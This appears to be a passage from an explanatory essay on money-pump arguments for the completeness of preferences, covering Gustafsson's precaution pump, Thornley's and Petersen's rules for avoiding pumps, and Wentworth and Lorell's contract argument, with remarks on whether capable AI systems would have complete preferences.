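Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A- and A ≻ A- ≻ B. (The two-measure agent would have the first ranking if it cared only about the second measure, and the second ranking if it cared only about the first measure.) One ranking supports swapping A for B, and the other supports swapping B for A-. Each swap is therefore defensible, but making both is not, because both rankings put A above A-. Gustafsson replies that the example, as stated, treats the agent as if it considered each swap in isolation. Rabinowicz suggested a repair in which the agent is mistakenly confident that it will stop at B. Gustafsson thinks the original problem remains, because the irrationality of making both swaps still gives the agent no guidance at any point along the way.

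One might also compare the agent at node 1 and the agent at node 2 to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does what is best given what the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended cyclic preferences by pointing out that this can happen to rational players. Gustafsson answers that the players want different things, whereas an agent's earlier and later selves have the same preferences and the later ones know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate.

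In Chang's example, the agent could coordinate its choices by taking B at node 2 whenever it has turned down A at node 1. But Gustafsson denies that rationality requires this, because of *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that whether a choice at a node is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At node 2 the agent can no longer get A, so its situation is the same as that of an agent that never owned A and is choosing between A- and B. Taking A- at node 2 is therefore not irrational, and the mistake must have come at node 1.

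The agent's regrets would fit this diagnosis. If it ends up with A-, it has a reason to regret the first swap, in which it gave up A, but not the second, in which it gave up B, because it doesn't prefer B to A-.

One could still defend going on at node 1 by saying that it is a mistake only if the agent later takes A-. Gustafsson held this view in 2016 but now rejects it, because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on something that hasn't happened yet. Under his *Principle of Future-Choice Independence*, the rationality of a choice can depend on the agent's predictions about its later choices, but not on the later choices themselves. So if going on is irrational for an agent that will take A-, it is also irrational for an otherwise identical agent that will take B.

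### The precaution rule

These principles lead to a rule that Gustafsson calls *Minimal Unidimensional Precaution*. Suppose an agent can take X now or later choose between Y and X-, where X- is a souring of X. If the agent strictly prefers X to X- and does not strictly prefer Y to X-, the rule requires it to take X now.

An agent that follows this rule keeps A at node 1, so Chang's pump can't exploit it. If this were the only pump, an agent could keep its preference gaps and avoid losses by choosing carefully.

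Gustafsson also defends a broader rule, *precautionary backward induction*, with an argument that he considers slightly less conclusive. An outcome of an option is *allowed* if the agent could reach it after choosing that option without making any further irrational choices. If the agent goes on at node 1, the allowed outcomes are A- and B. It prefers A to A- and prefers neither A- nor B to A, so going on could lead to something worse than A but nothing better. Under the rule, it is irrational to choose one option over another if the agent prefers some allowed outcome of the second to some allowed outcome of the first, but prefers no allowed outcome of the first to any allowed outcome of the second.

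The rule is puzzling when the agent knows what it will do. Suppose it always settles gaps by taking the option that scores higher on the second measure. At node 1 it can then be certain that it would take B at node 2, so it seems to have no reason for caution. Gustafsson points out that his derivation makes no assumptions about the agent's beliefs, so its premises are as plausible for this agent as for any other. He thinks people find the result odd because they assume that abandoning this tie-breaking rule at node 2 would be irrational. That assumption would block his derivation, but it contradicts Decision-Tree Separability, which he defends separately.

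Caution doesn't help in every series of choices. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond described a set-up that Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump. At node 1 the agent chooses which of two pairs it will later choose from. One pair is A- and B, and the other is A and B-, where B- is the souring of B that scores (0.8, 2.8). The agent could end up with A- from the first pair when the second offered A, or with B- from the second when the first offered B, so neither precautionary rule favours either pair. But this pump is also non-forcing, since the agent may end up with A or B, and the trader again risks doing no more than swapping one for the other.

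### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson's own construction, the Precaution Money Pump, has four offers. The agent again starts with A. Accepting any offer ends the series, and declining all four leaves the agent with A. A-- is a souring of A-.

| Node | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gets A- (2.8, 0.8) | goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | gets A-- (2.6, 0.6) | goes on to node 3 |
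| 3 | gets B (1, 3) | goes on to node 4 |
| 4 | gets B- (0.8, 2.8) | keeps A (3, 1) |

The agent reasons backward from the last offer.

1. At node 4 it has a gap between B- and A, so it might take either.
2. At node 3 it can have B now or move on to a choice between B- and A. It prefers B to B- and doesn't prefer A to B-, so by the precaution rule it must take B.
3. At node 2 the choice is therefore in effect between A-- and B. The agent has a gap between these too, so it might take either.
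4. At node 1 it can have A- now or move on to what is in effect a choice between A-- and B. It prefers A- to A-- and doesn't prefer B to A--, so by the precaution rule it must take A-.

The agent pays at once and ends up with A-, although it could have kept A by declining every offer. This is a forcing pump, because the only choice the agent makes is required. It resembles the pump in which Alex paid a dollar up front to keep a computer. The loss can be much larger if small differences in money don't disturb the pattern of preferences. A trader can then ask for a large sum to go away and, if the agent refuses, run a long series of similar rounds in which the price gradually falls.

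The pump requires the gap to persist when either option is soured, so that A-- is still incomparable to B, and B- to A. Gustafsson's definition of a gap guarantees only that it persists under some souring of at least one option. To cover the other option, he adds a premise called *Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity*. A gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare, and he finds it plausible that if this perplexity remains after a small loss in one option, it also remains after a small loss in the other.

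This is easy to check for the two-measure agent. It has a gap only when each option scores strictly higher on one of the measures, and a small enough reduction in either option's scores won't change that. If the smallest possible payment is too large, the trader can ask for a small chance of a payment instead of a certain payment. A harder case is someone who can't compare existing with never having existed, because there may be no slightly worse version of never existing. Gustafsson sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to prospects that the agent could face in some decision.

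### Trusting oneself after a mistake

A standard objection to this kind of backward reasoning is that the agent must assume it would choose rationally at node 4 just after choosing irrationally at node 3. It can reach node 4 only by declining B at node 3, which the precaution rule forbids. It is hard to see why a rational agent would have to trust itself in that situation.

Gustafsson avoids the problem with a weaker assumption. The agent needs to stay rational, and to trust that it will, only at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice. The proof rules out these nodes one at a time.

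Suppose the agent could reach node 4 without making an irrational choice. It would still be rational there, so it might take either B- or A. The precaution rule would then have required it to take B at node 3, so declining B would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

Suppose instead that the agent could reach node 3 without an irrational choice. Declining the offer there must be irrational, since otherwise the agent could also reach node 4 without an irrational choice. So it would take B at node 3. At node 2 it might then take A-- or go on to get B, so the precaution rule required it to take A- at node 1, which is another contradiction.

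In the remaining case, the agent can reach node 2 without an irrational choice but cannot go past it without one. Declining at node 2 is then irrational, so the agent would take A--. But it prefers A-, which it could have had at node 1. Declining the first offer is therefore irrational in every case, so the agent has to pay.

### The premises

Gustafsson lists ten premises for the whole argument.

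| Premise | Content | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice | Working back from node 4 to node 1 |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept by walking away | Counting the loss as irrational |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one of the options | Separating gaps from indifference (true by definition) |
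| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other | Providing sourings of both A and B |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to turn down X and then take a less preferred souring of X from the choice that follows | Deriving the precaution rule |
| Rational Decomposition | An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order | Deriving the precaution rule |
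| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later | Deriving the precaution rule |
| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach | Deriving the precaution rule, and leaving B- open at node 4 |
| Possibility of the pump | An agent could face these four offers | Making the pump a genuine test |
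| Preferential Invulnerability | If preferences force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation | Extending the verdict to agents that never meet such a trader |

The last premise reflects the idea that rationality does not depend on luck. Two agents with the same preferences are equally rational even if only one ever meets a clever trader.

Anyone who accepts the precaution rule outright can drop Single Sourings, Rational Decomposition and Future-Choice Independence, because these serve only to derive it. The argument therefore depends mainly on that rule and on Separability. Without the rule, the agent could decline B at node 3 and B- at node 4, keeping A without ever choosing against its preferences. The pump would then be non-forcing, like Chang's.

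This is an important difference from the pump against circular preferences, where Alex paid up front because Alex could predict the later choices, each of which followed from a strict preference. The agent with a gap pays to avoid results that its preferences allow but don't require. Gustafsson's premises require it to pay even if it is certain that it would decline all four offers, so it would give up 0.2 on each measure to guard against something it is sure won't happen. Critics can reasonably see this as evidence that one of the premises is false. A defender can answer that the agent's preferences don't support its certainty, because at node 4 they don't favour A over B-.

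The set-up also requires that the agent could keep A. Otherwise, A- would not be a payment for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson stipulates that every plan in his examples is available, meaning that the agent could intentionally follow it from start to finish. So the agent could intentionally decline every offer. In Alex's case, Gustafsson could blame the circular preferences for the payment, because they conflict with the plan of refusing every trade. But in the four-offer pump, none of the agent's strict preferences conflicts with declining every offer, and a conflict arises only after we add the precaution rule.

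The philosopher Johanna Thoma has a more general objection to money-pump arguments, which use backward induction and also condemn plans that lead to a loss. On one view of instrumental rationality, an agent should get the best of what is open to it now. This supports backward induction, in which the agent predicts its choice at each node from the options that remain. On another view, the agent should do well by its preferences over everything that was open to it at the beginning, which supports condemning plans that lead to a loss. Thoma argues that neither view supports both parts of the argument. In Chang's example, the two views disagree about taking A-, which is acceptable given what is still open at node 2 but not given what was open at node 1. Gustafsson sees no reason not to accept both views, since they never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory. If other agents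 are forced to violate one of them, he concludes that their preferences are irrational. But someone who doubts that rationality requires completeness could equally conclude that one of the two standards is too strict.

The premise about single sourings rules out more than being exploited. At node 3 the agent would keep A by walking away. If it declines B and then takes B-, it has not paid for something it already had, because B- is a souring of B and not of A. Under the premise, this sequence is still irrational, because B was available a moment earlier. Elsewhere, Gustafsson denies that choosing a worse result than one could have had is always a sign of irrationality, because even agents with clearly rational preferences would do so in some infinite series of trades. The two claims are consistent, since the premise applies only to short series like Chang's. But the premise still needs more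 support than the intuition against handing money to an exploiter.

In 2025, Gustafsson published another defence of the axiom, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, in *Theory and Decision*. Rejecting the precaution rule would therefore undermine his 2022 argument without settling whether completeness can be defended another way.

### What the other axioms borrow

Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms depend on the one for completeness, and some of them depend on each other as well.

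| Requirement | What its pump assumes about the agent's preferences |
|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | None of the four axioms |
| Completeness | None of the other three axioms |
| Transitivity | Completeness |
| Independence | Completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | Completeness, transitivity and independence |

For continuity, he finds only an argument that is "almost a money-pump argument".

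The money-pump argument for transitivity depends partly on completeness. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader can exploit it whether or not its other preferences are complete. But an agent might instead violate transitivity by finding A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, with a gap between A and C. Gustafsson has no separate pump for this pattern and excludes it because it violates completeness. His further arguments against patterns that involve indifference, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, rely on the fact that any souring breaks a tie. They don't carry over to agents with gaps, because a gap can remain after a souring.

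A trader may seem able to exploit the pattern with the gap directly. Suppose a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to Palo Alto, but has a gap between Berkeley and Palo Alto. The trader first offers a free choice between Berkeley and Palo Alto. If the traveller picks Palo Alto, the trader offers to upgrade it to San Francisco for a penny, and then to Berkeley for another. A traveller who picks Palo Alto and accepts both upgrades pays two cents for Berkeley, which was free at the start.

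A traveller who looks ahead will see that accepting the first upgrade leads to the second. So picking Palo Alto at the start leads to a choice between staying there and Berkeley minus two cents, and the traveller may also have a gap between these two options. This is Chang's pump again, with Berkeley as A, Palo Alto as B, and Berkeley minus two cents as A-. The traveller might lose two cents but doesn't have to, and the precaution rule would prevent the loss. The set-up adds nothing to the case against gaps, which is consistent with Gustafsson's 2016 conclusion that the standard pump for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete.

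Without completeness, these pumps show only that an agent's strict preferences should not form cycles. This is a much weaker requirement than having a utility function. The two-measure agent satisfies transitivity and independence, but the pumps do not show that every agent with incomplete preferences should.

### Irrational gaps and capable agents

Even a sound version of the 2022 argument would show only that gaps in preferences are irrational. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes this from the claim that advanced artificial agents will not have such gaps. To predict that they won't, we would have to replace the argument's premises about what is rational with premises about what AI systems do, and some of the premises look much less plausible in that form.

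Preferential Invulnerability is one example, because a situation that neither an AI system nor its developers ever encounter puts no pressure on the system's preferences.

The precaution rule is another. As a prediction, it would mean that a capable system offered the four trades will pay at node 1. Suppose developers trained a system on this series and rewarded it for higher scores on both measures. A- scores lower than A on both, so training would discourage the payment. The system could stop paying by completing its ranking of A and B. But it could also leave them unranked and learn to decline the offers, which would violate the precaution rule. The training signal gives no obvious reason to expect the first change rather than the second.

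Chang's simpler pump may be more relevant to predicting behaviour, even though it is weaker as an argument about rationality. A system that settles gaps at random will sometimes end up with A-, and over many trades those losses could add up, which would put pressure on the system to change. But the precaution rule removes the loss without removing the gap, since the system can keep A at node 1.

Conversely, preference gaps might be perfectly rational, and capable systems might still lack them because developers want systems that rank any two options consistently. Developers' aims and training methods would then explain why the systems have no gaps, without any need for a money pump.

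An agent does not need complete preferences to get through the four-offer pump without loss. Wentworth's committee, whose members can each veto a trade, would refuse all four offers. Both members would veto A- and A--, and the member that cares about the first measure would veto B and B-. The committee would keep A and still have a gap between A and B. To support the prediction that capable agents will lack gaps because gaps are harmful, one would have to show that decision rules like the committee's fail in other situations or have disadvantages of their own.

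## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid every money pump?

Wentworth's committee avoids the four-offer pump by refusing every trade between options separated by a preferential gap. Thornley proposed a policy that leaves the agent more freedom. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down.

In Chang's pump, an agent with this policy may keep A at node 1 or go on. If it goes on, it has turned down A, so at node 2 the policy rules out A- and the agent takes B. It ends up with A or B, so the trader never gets a payment for nothing. The agent still has a gap between A- and B, and could have taken either if it had never been offered A.

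### A policy about refused options

Thornley argues that following the policy never means acting against a strict preference. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what offers it will get, and can reason backward from the later choices.

Suppose the agent can take X now, or go on and choose between Y and Z. An agent that looks ahead would take X if both Y and Z were worse, so if it goes on, at least one of them is not worse than X. The policy could force the agent to act against a preference only if it forbade Y for being worse than X and left only Z, even though the agent prefers Y to Z. But then X ≻ Y ≻ Z, and by transitivity X ≻ Z. Both options would be worse than X, which contradicts the earlier step. Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger problems.

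The proof fails without transitivity. Suppose the traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to Palo Alto, but has a preference gap between Berkeley and Palo Alto. The traveller can take Berkeley now or go on to a choice between San Francisco and Palo Alto. Going on seems acceptable because Palo Alto is not worse than Berkeley. But the policy then forbids San Francisco, because it is worse than Berkeley, which the traveller has turned down. The traveller must therefore go to Palo Alto despite preferring San Francisco.

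Thornley also claims that the policy protects the agent from every possible money pump for completeness. In the four-offer pump, the policy does stop an agent that has declined A- from taking A--, and one that has declined B from taking B-. But at node 1 the agent hasn't declined anything, so the policy alone doesn't stop it from accepting A-. Suppose the agent knows that it would take B at node 3. Declining the first offer then leads to B, and since the agent has a gap between A- and B, it may accept A- even though it could have kept A. To rule this out, the agent also has to compare whole plans at the start, including the plan of declining every offer.

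### Petersen's rule

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) responds to Wentworth and Lorell's argument that agents with incomplete preferences will follow dominated strategies. It gives a rule that compares whole plans. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works on it, and *opportunistic* if no non-forcing pump works on it either.

The rule does not require transitive preferences. It requires *Suzumura consistency*, a weaker condition from the economist Kotaro Suzumura:

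if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

An agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent if they contain no loop that includes a strict preference. The traveller's preferences meet this condition, although they are not transitive. Preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when they have a completion, meaning a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all of them and fills the gaps.

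Gustafsson defends the same condition with a money pump that does not assume completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. Because it strictly prefers A to B, there should be a slightly worse version of A, call it A⁻, that it still prefers to B. The agent is indifferent between C and A, so it prefers C to A⁻. A⁻, B and C therefore form a cycle of strict preferences, which a trader can exploit by asking for the fee up front. This argument supports the consistency that Petersen's rule needs without also requiring the agent to have complete preferences.

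The next ingredient is *strong maximality*, a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option that it likes strictly less than another available one. It then eliminates any option that it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this second step until it can eliminate nothing more. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, is indifferent between coffee and cocoa, and has a gap between tea and cocoa. Ordinary maximality allows tea or cocoa, but strong maximality allows only tea, because cocoa is exactly as good as coffee, which has been eliminated. Bradley proves that this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. If preferences are transitive, the second step makes no difference, because any option preferred to coffee is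 also preferred to cocoa.

Petersen's own rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, adds a tie-breaker. Let Ω(n) be the set of plans still available at node n, let n₀ be the first node, and let M(S) be the strongly maximal plans in a set S. The agent may follow plan p at node n if and only if

(a) p ∈ M(Ω(n)), and

(b) there is no q ∈ M(Ω(n)) such that q ∈ M(Ω(n₀)) and p ∉ M(Ω(n₀)).

The first condition requires p to be acceptable now. The second requires that, if any plans that are acceptable now were also acceptable at the start, the agent choose one of them. Since the agent only chooses among plans that meet the first condition, the rule never requires it to act against a preference.

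The next table applies the rule to the four-offer pump, with the two-measure agent's scores from before. Each plan appears under the outcome it leads to.

| Node | Still reachable | Acceptable now | The rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-, A--, B, B-, A | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A--, B, B-, A | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | B, B-, A | A, B | A, B |
| 4 | B-, A | A, B- | A |

The agent declines the first two offers because neither A- nor A-- is acceptable while A is available. At node 3 it may take B or continue. At node 4 it has a gap between A and B-, so both are now acceptable. But at the start A was acceptable and B- was not, because B was available and better than B-. The agent therefore keeps A. The tie-breaker matters only at this last node.

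### What the theorems cover

Petersen proves separate results for different ways of choosing in a series, all for decision problems with finitely many plans.

| Way of choosing | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong maximality | Without uncertainty, no forcing pump works, but non-forcing ones still can |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Without uncertainty, the agent can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others |
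| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Under uncertainty, acceptable plans stay acceptable, provided that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated | Strong maximality | The agent may still end up with a dominated outcome |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | The agent avoids dominated plans, with or without uncertainty, even if the chance of an event depends on its later plans |
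| Resolute | Picks an acceptable plan and keeps to it | The agent avoids dominated plans by construction, so Petersen gives no formal proof |

The result for myopic agents follows directly from Suzumura consistency, which rules out preference loops containing a strict preference. To force a loss, a trader would need a chain of trades that the agent's preferences require and that leaves the agent with something strictly worse than it started with. Such a chain would form one of these loops. Gustafsson's four-offer pump is not a counterexample, because the precaution rule, not the agent's preferences alone, forces the payment there.

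A sophisticated agent has to predict its later choices, but its preferences don't determine what it will do when it faces a preferential gap. Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz in which the agent works through the rest of the problem once for each acceptable choice, then compares the results. Even so, strong maximality can fail without the tie-breaker, because backward induction compares only the options available at each node.

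The result for sophisticated agents covers some unusual problems, such as one in which a predictor decides what to put in a box by forecasting what the agent will do after looking inside. The agent's later plan then affects the chance of finding something there. The result for naive agents excludes this case.

Uncertainty also makes it necessary to keep track of whole plans. Suppose a fair coin is about to land. If it lands heads, the agent can have A (3, 1) or C (1.8, 1.8), and if it lands tails, B (1, 3) or C. There are four plans:

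| If heads | If tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | (2, 2) |
| A | C | (2.4, 1.4) |
| C | B | (1.4, 2.4) |
| C | C | (1.8, 1.8) |

Before the toss, the last plan is worse than the first on both measures, and the other three plans are acceptable. After the toss, the agent has a gap between C and the alternative, whichever way the coin lands. An agent that considered only its current options might therefore take C in both cases. Thornley's policy would not prevent this, because the agent has not turned anything down. Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents it only if the agent remembers what it had planned to do if the coin landed the other way. The agent may take C after heads if it had planned to take B after tails, but not if it had planned to take C either way.

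Not everyone would call taking C both ways a mistake. Petersen's results under uncertainty represent the agent by a set of functions that rank gambles by their expected values, which is why the first plan beats the last. Lederman rejects independence for agents with incomplete preferences. On his view, an agent that prefers neither A nor B to C need not prefer an even chance of A or B to C. Petersen's results don't cover such an agent.

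### Should refused options matter?

Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule both let a choice depend on options the agent can no longer reach. At node 2 of Chang's pump, for example, Thornley's policy forbids an agent that gave up A from choosing A-, but doesn't forbid this to an agent that never had A. Both therefore conflict with Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach.

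Gustafsson discusses the conflict as part of his case against resolute choice. He finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and objects to all of them.

| Version | What happens when the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | It follows the plan even when it prefers not to | It is irrational to choose against one's preference at the time of the choice |
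| Revision | Its preferences change to favour the plan | If it must change its preferences to escape a pump, the original ones still seem irrational |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to abandon the plan | Planning does not remove abilities, and a device that did would be an extra option that the pump doesn't include |
| Second-Order | It gains a higher-level preference for steadfastness | Such a preference should already count among its ordinary preferences |
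| Fine-Grained | Keeping to the plan becomes part of the outcome | Having adopted a plan is no reason to care about keeping to it |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | If it does not prefer the plan, nothing makes deviating irrational |

Alex's circular preferences show the difference between the first version and the last. To keep the P and all $100, Alex would have to refuse the final offer of an R while preferring the R to the P. An agent with preference gaps never has to choose against its preferences in the four-offer pump, because when it keeps A instead of taking B- at node 4, it has no preference between them. Gustafsson agrees that his objection to counter-preferential choice doesn't apply here. He also acknowledges that if rationality required the Conservative Approach, his argument for completeness would fail.

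Gustafsson replied to Thornley that the policy is the Conservative Approach and is not new. The two differ slightly, since a conservative agent that planned to keep A must decline B at node 3, while Thornley's policy lets the agent change its mind. Gustafsson's objection applies to both, however. At node 2 of Chang's pump, A is gone and A- is not worse than the only alternative, so he sees no reason for the agent to reject A-. The same goes for node 4 of the longer pump. The agent originally had a reason not to plan on getting B-, because it could get B instead, but that reason no longer applies once B is gone.

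One could reply that an agent should assume its earlier choices were rational. Going on at node 1 was rational only if the agent would then take B, so at node 2 it should take B. Gustafsson answers that the agent has no reason at node 2 to care whether its choice at node 1 was rational, because it has already lost the chance to keep A, whatever it chooses now.

But the policy differs from ordinary sunk-cost reasoning. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive misses something they would rather have done that evening. An agent that chooses B over A- because it once turned down A isn't giving up anything it prefers, since it doesn't prefer A- to B. It has to choose between them somehow, and remembering that it turned down A lets it avoid a loss.

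This makes the policy sensible to adopt, but it does not make breaking the policy at node 2 irrational. Gustafsson's opponents would need to show that it is irrational to refute his argument about rationality. A prediction about AI systems doesn't depend on that dispute. Gustafsson says that the Conservative Approach violates separability only if we treat it as a requirement. A system could follow it as a fixed habit and never make a choice at node 2 or node 4 that he would call irrational. He would still object if the system declined B at node 3, because his precaution rule applies even to an agent that knows it won't take B-. But the system would lose nothing by declining.

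A more practical objection is that resolute choice may be difficult to carry out. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) accepts that a resolute agent can depart from expected utility theory without following dominated strategies, but questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible. This worry is serious for someone who must resist a temptation, but less so for an agent that has no preference for deviating. The paper also raises a computational problem. *Dynamic programming*, a standard method for long decision problems, works backward from the end and solves each part without considering how the agent got there. When choices depend on other parts of the decision tree, this method can at best help with the solution. Thornley's policy needs only a list of refused options, but Petersen's rule may require the agent to remember whole plans.

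### Offers that come as a surprise

Petersen's results cover an agent that is unsure what it will be offered, as long as it has a probability for each possibility, but they do not automatically extend to an offer the agent has never considered.

Thornley assumed that the agent knows what offers it will receive, because a loss to a better-informed trader may reflect ignorance rather than a defect in the agent's preferences. The assumption makes sense for judging whether preferences are irrational. But AI systems will often receive offers they weren't told about, and in a later discussion Thornley said he had become less convinced that the assumption is reasonable for predicting what advanced systems will do.

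He added that a pump like the one against the traveller seems to work if the agent doesn't know what offers will follow. A traveller who picks Palo Alto without expecting offers to upgrade to San Francisco and then Berkeley, for a penny each, will accept both, paying two cents for a trip that was free at the start. Thornley's policy would block the first upgrade, because San Francisco is worse than the Berkeley trip the traveller turned down. But the traveller would rather pay a penny for San Francisco than keep Palo Alto, so in this case the policy does require acting against a strict preference. Thornley concluded that we may have some reason to expect advanced AI systems to have transitive preferences, though he thought other considerations were reasons to expect the opposite.

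This gives no similar reason to expect complete preferences. Suppose an agent has transitive preferences, follows Thornley's policy, accepts any offer it strictly prefers to what it has, and can always refuse an offer and keep what it has. Then what it holds is never worse than anything it has turned down or given up:

1. At the start, it has turned nothing down.
2. If it accepts an item, the policy ensures that the item is not worse than anything it turned down earlier, and it would not swap what it has for something worse.
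3. If it refuses an item, it does not prefer that item to what it has.

The policy also never blocks an offer that the agent strictly prefers to what it has. If a refused option were better than the new item, and the new item were better than what the agent has, then by transitivity the refused option would be better than what the agent has. The three steps rule this out. So even a trader who reveals one offer at a time can't get this agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

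Unexpectedly losing what it holds can still hurt the agent. Suppose it swaps A for B, B then becomes unavailable, and only A- and A-- remain. Thornley's policy forbids both because they are worse than A, so the agent needs another rule. Petersen's rule lets it take A-, because the tie-breaker has no effect when no remaining option was acceptable at the start. The agent that adds its two scores is no better protected, since it is indifferent between A and B and might have made the same swap.

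Complete preferences don't prevent missed opportunities either. In Petersen's example, an agent chooses between A and what it thinks is only B, then learns too late that choosing B would also have let it get A+. An agent with a gap between A and B might take A and regret it, but so might an agent that is indifferent between them. Petersen finds that intransitive preferences can cause extra trouble when unexpected options appear, for much the same reason as in the traveller's case, and therefore assumes transitivity there.

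But each refusal restricts what the agent may choose later. An agent that has turned down A will always choose B over A-, and an observer who saw only those later choices might conclude that it strictly prefers B to A-.

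## Does an agent that avoids the pumps behave as if its preferences were complete?

If refusing options removes enough preference gaps from an agent's behaviour, the coherence argument could correctly describe how capable agents act, even though no theorem supports it.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue for the stronger claim that an agent with preferential gaps has a reason to fill them, because it would then do better by its own standards. Wentworth gave up his earlier view of agents as committees when Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the members could make contracts with each other.

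### Two people and a pizza

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both like the new one better. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they have preference gaps between anchovy and each of the other two.

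Under the proposed contract, John and David each give up their veto. The pair will then sometimes move from mushroom to anchovy and sometimes from anchovy to pepperoni. If the two moves happen equally often, they get as much anchovy as before, less mushroom and more pepperoni, which they both prefer.

If the moves are not equally common, one of them may end up worse off. Suppose they start with mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, each equally likely, and then receive one offer, which is pepperoni with probability 3/5, mushroom with probability 1/5 and anchovy with probability 1/5.

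| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2/15 | 8/15 | 5/15 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 1/15 | 11/15 | 3/15 | 2.53 | 2.13 |
| John drops his, David drops his with probability 1/3 | 1/15 | 9/15 | 5/15 | 2.27 | 2.27 |

David would refuse the second agreement because it lowers the chance of anchovy too much. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by drawing lots when the contract is signed. In the last row, the chance of anchovy is the same as with no contract, and 1/15 of the probability has moved from mushroom to pepperoni.

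A utility function now describes the pair's choices, whatever the result of the draw. If David drops his veto, pepperoni ranks above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy are in effect tied, and both rank above mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers X to Y but has no preference between either of them and a third option Z. A, A- and B are such a trio for the agent that scores its options on two measures. They argue that a random contract can always shift probability from Y to X without changing the chance of Z. Once no such trio remains, the options fall into ranked levels, and numbering the levels gives a utility function. A single agent could get the same benefit by committing in advance to certain trades.

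They present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. John and David must agree about how likely each offer is, and they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A commenter added that some changes are irreversible. For example, neither man would agree to die so that the other could live, because no later trade could make up for it.

### Thornley's reply

The contract helps because the veto rule wastes opportunities. Suppose the agent with two measures owns A (3, 1) and knows it can swap A for B (1, 3), and then B for A+ (3.2, 1.2). Under the veto rule it refuses the first swap and keeps A, although it could have had A+. Economists have studied a similar rule called *inertia*. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes it as a rule under which the decision maker leaves a default option only for something it prefers.

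Thornley replied that an agent with gaps needn't follow this rule. Under his *Caprice Rule*, the agent rejects a series of trades if another available series leads to something at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the remaining series. Since the agent can get A+, it will not keep A. It swaps A for B, then either keeps B or takes A+. A commitment could not improve on this, and the agent still has its gaps. When offered A or B with no later trades, it may take either.

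The rule requires foresight, so a short-sighted agent might keep A and never find out about A+. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won, and points out that an agent unaware of its loss has no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer could fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, but may have reasons to leave them alone. The coherence argument, moreover, was supposed to show that advanced agents would complete their own preferences.

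Filling the gaps may not even help the designer. Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two situations, each with probability 1/2. In one, choosing B leads to a later offer of A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other, choosing A leads to a later offer of B+, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the chance of a mistake is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. If the first situation has probability 0.6, a commitment to choose B reduces the chance of a mistake to 0.4. Giving the agent foresight would reduce it to zero.

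Wentworth answered that even a far-sighted agent usually doesn't know which trades it will be offered. Thornley extended his rule to cover this. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent will be offered A+ after it swaps A for B, and it plans to accept if so. Swapping then gives it an even chance of A+ or B, which averages 2.1 on both measures. The agent has a gap between that lottery and A, so it may swap or keep A.

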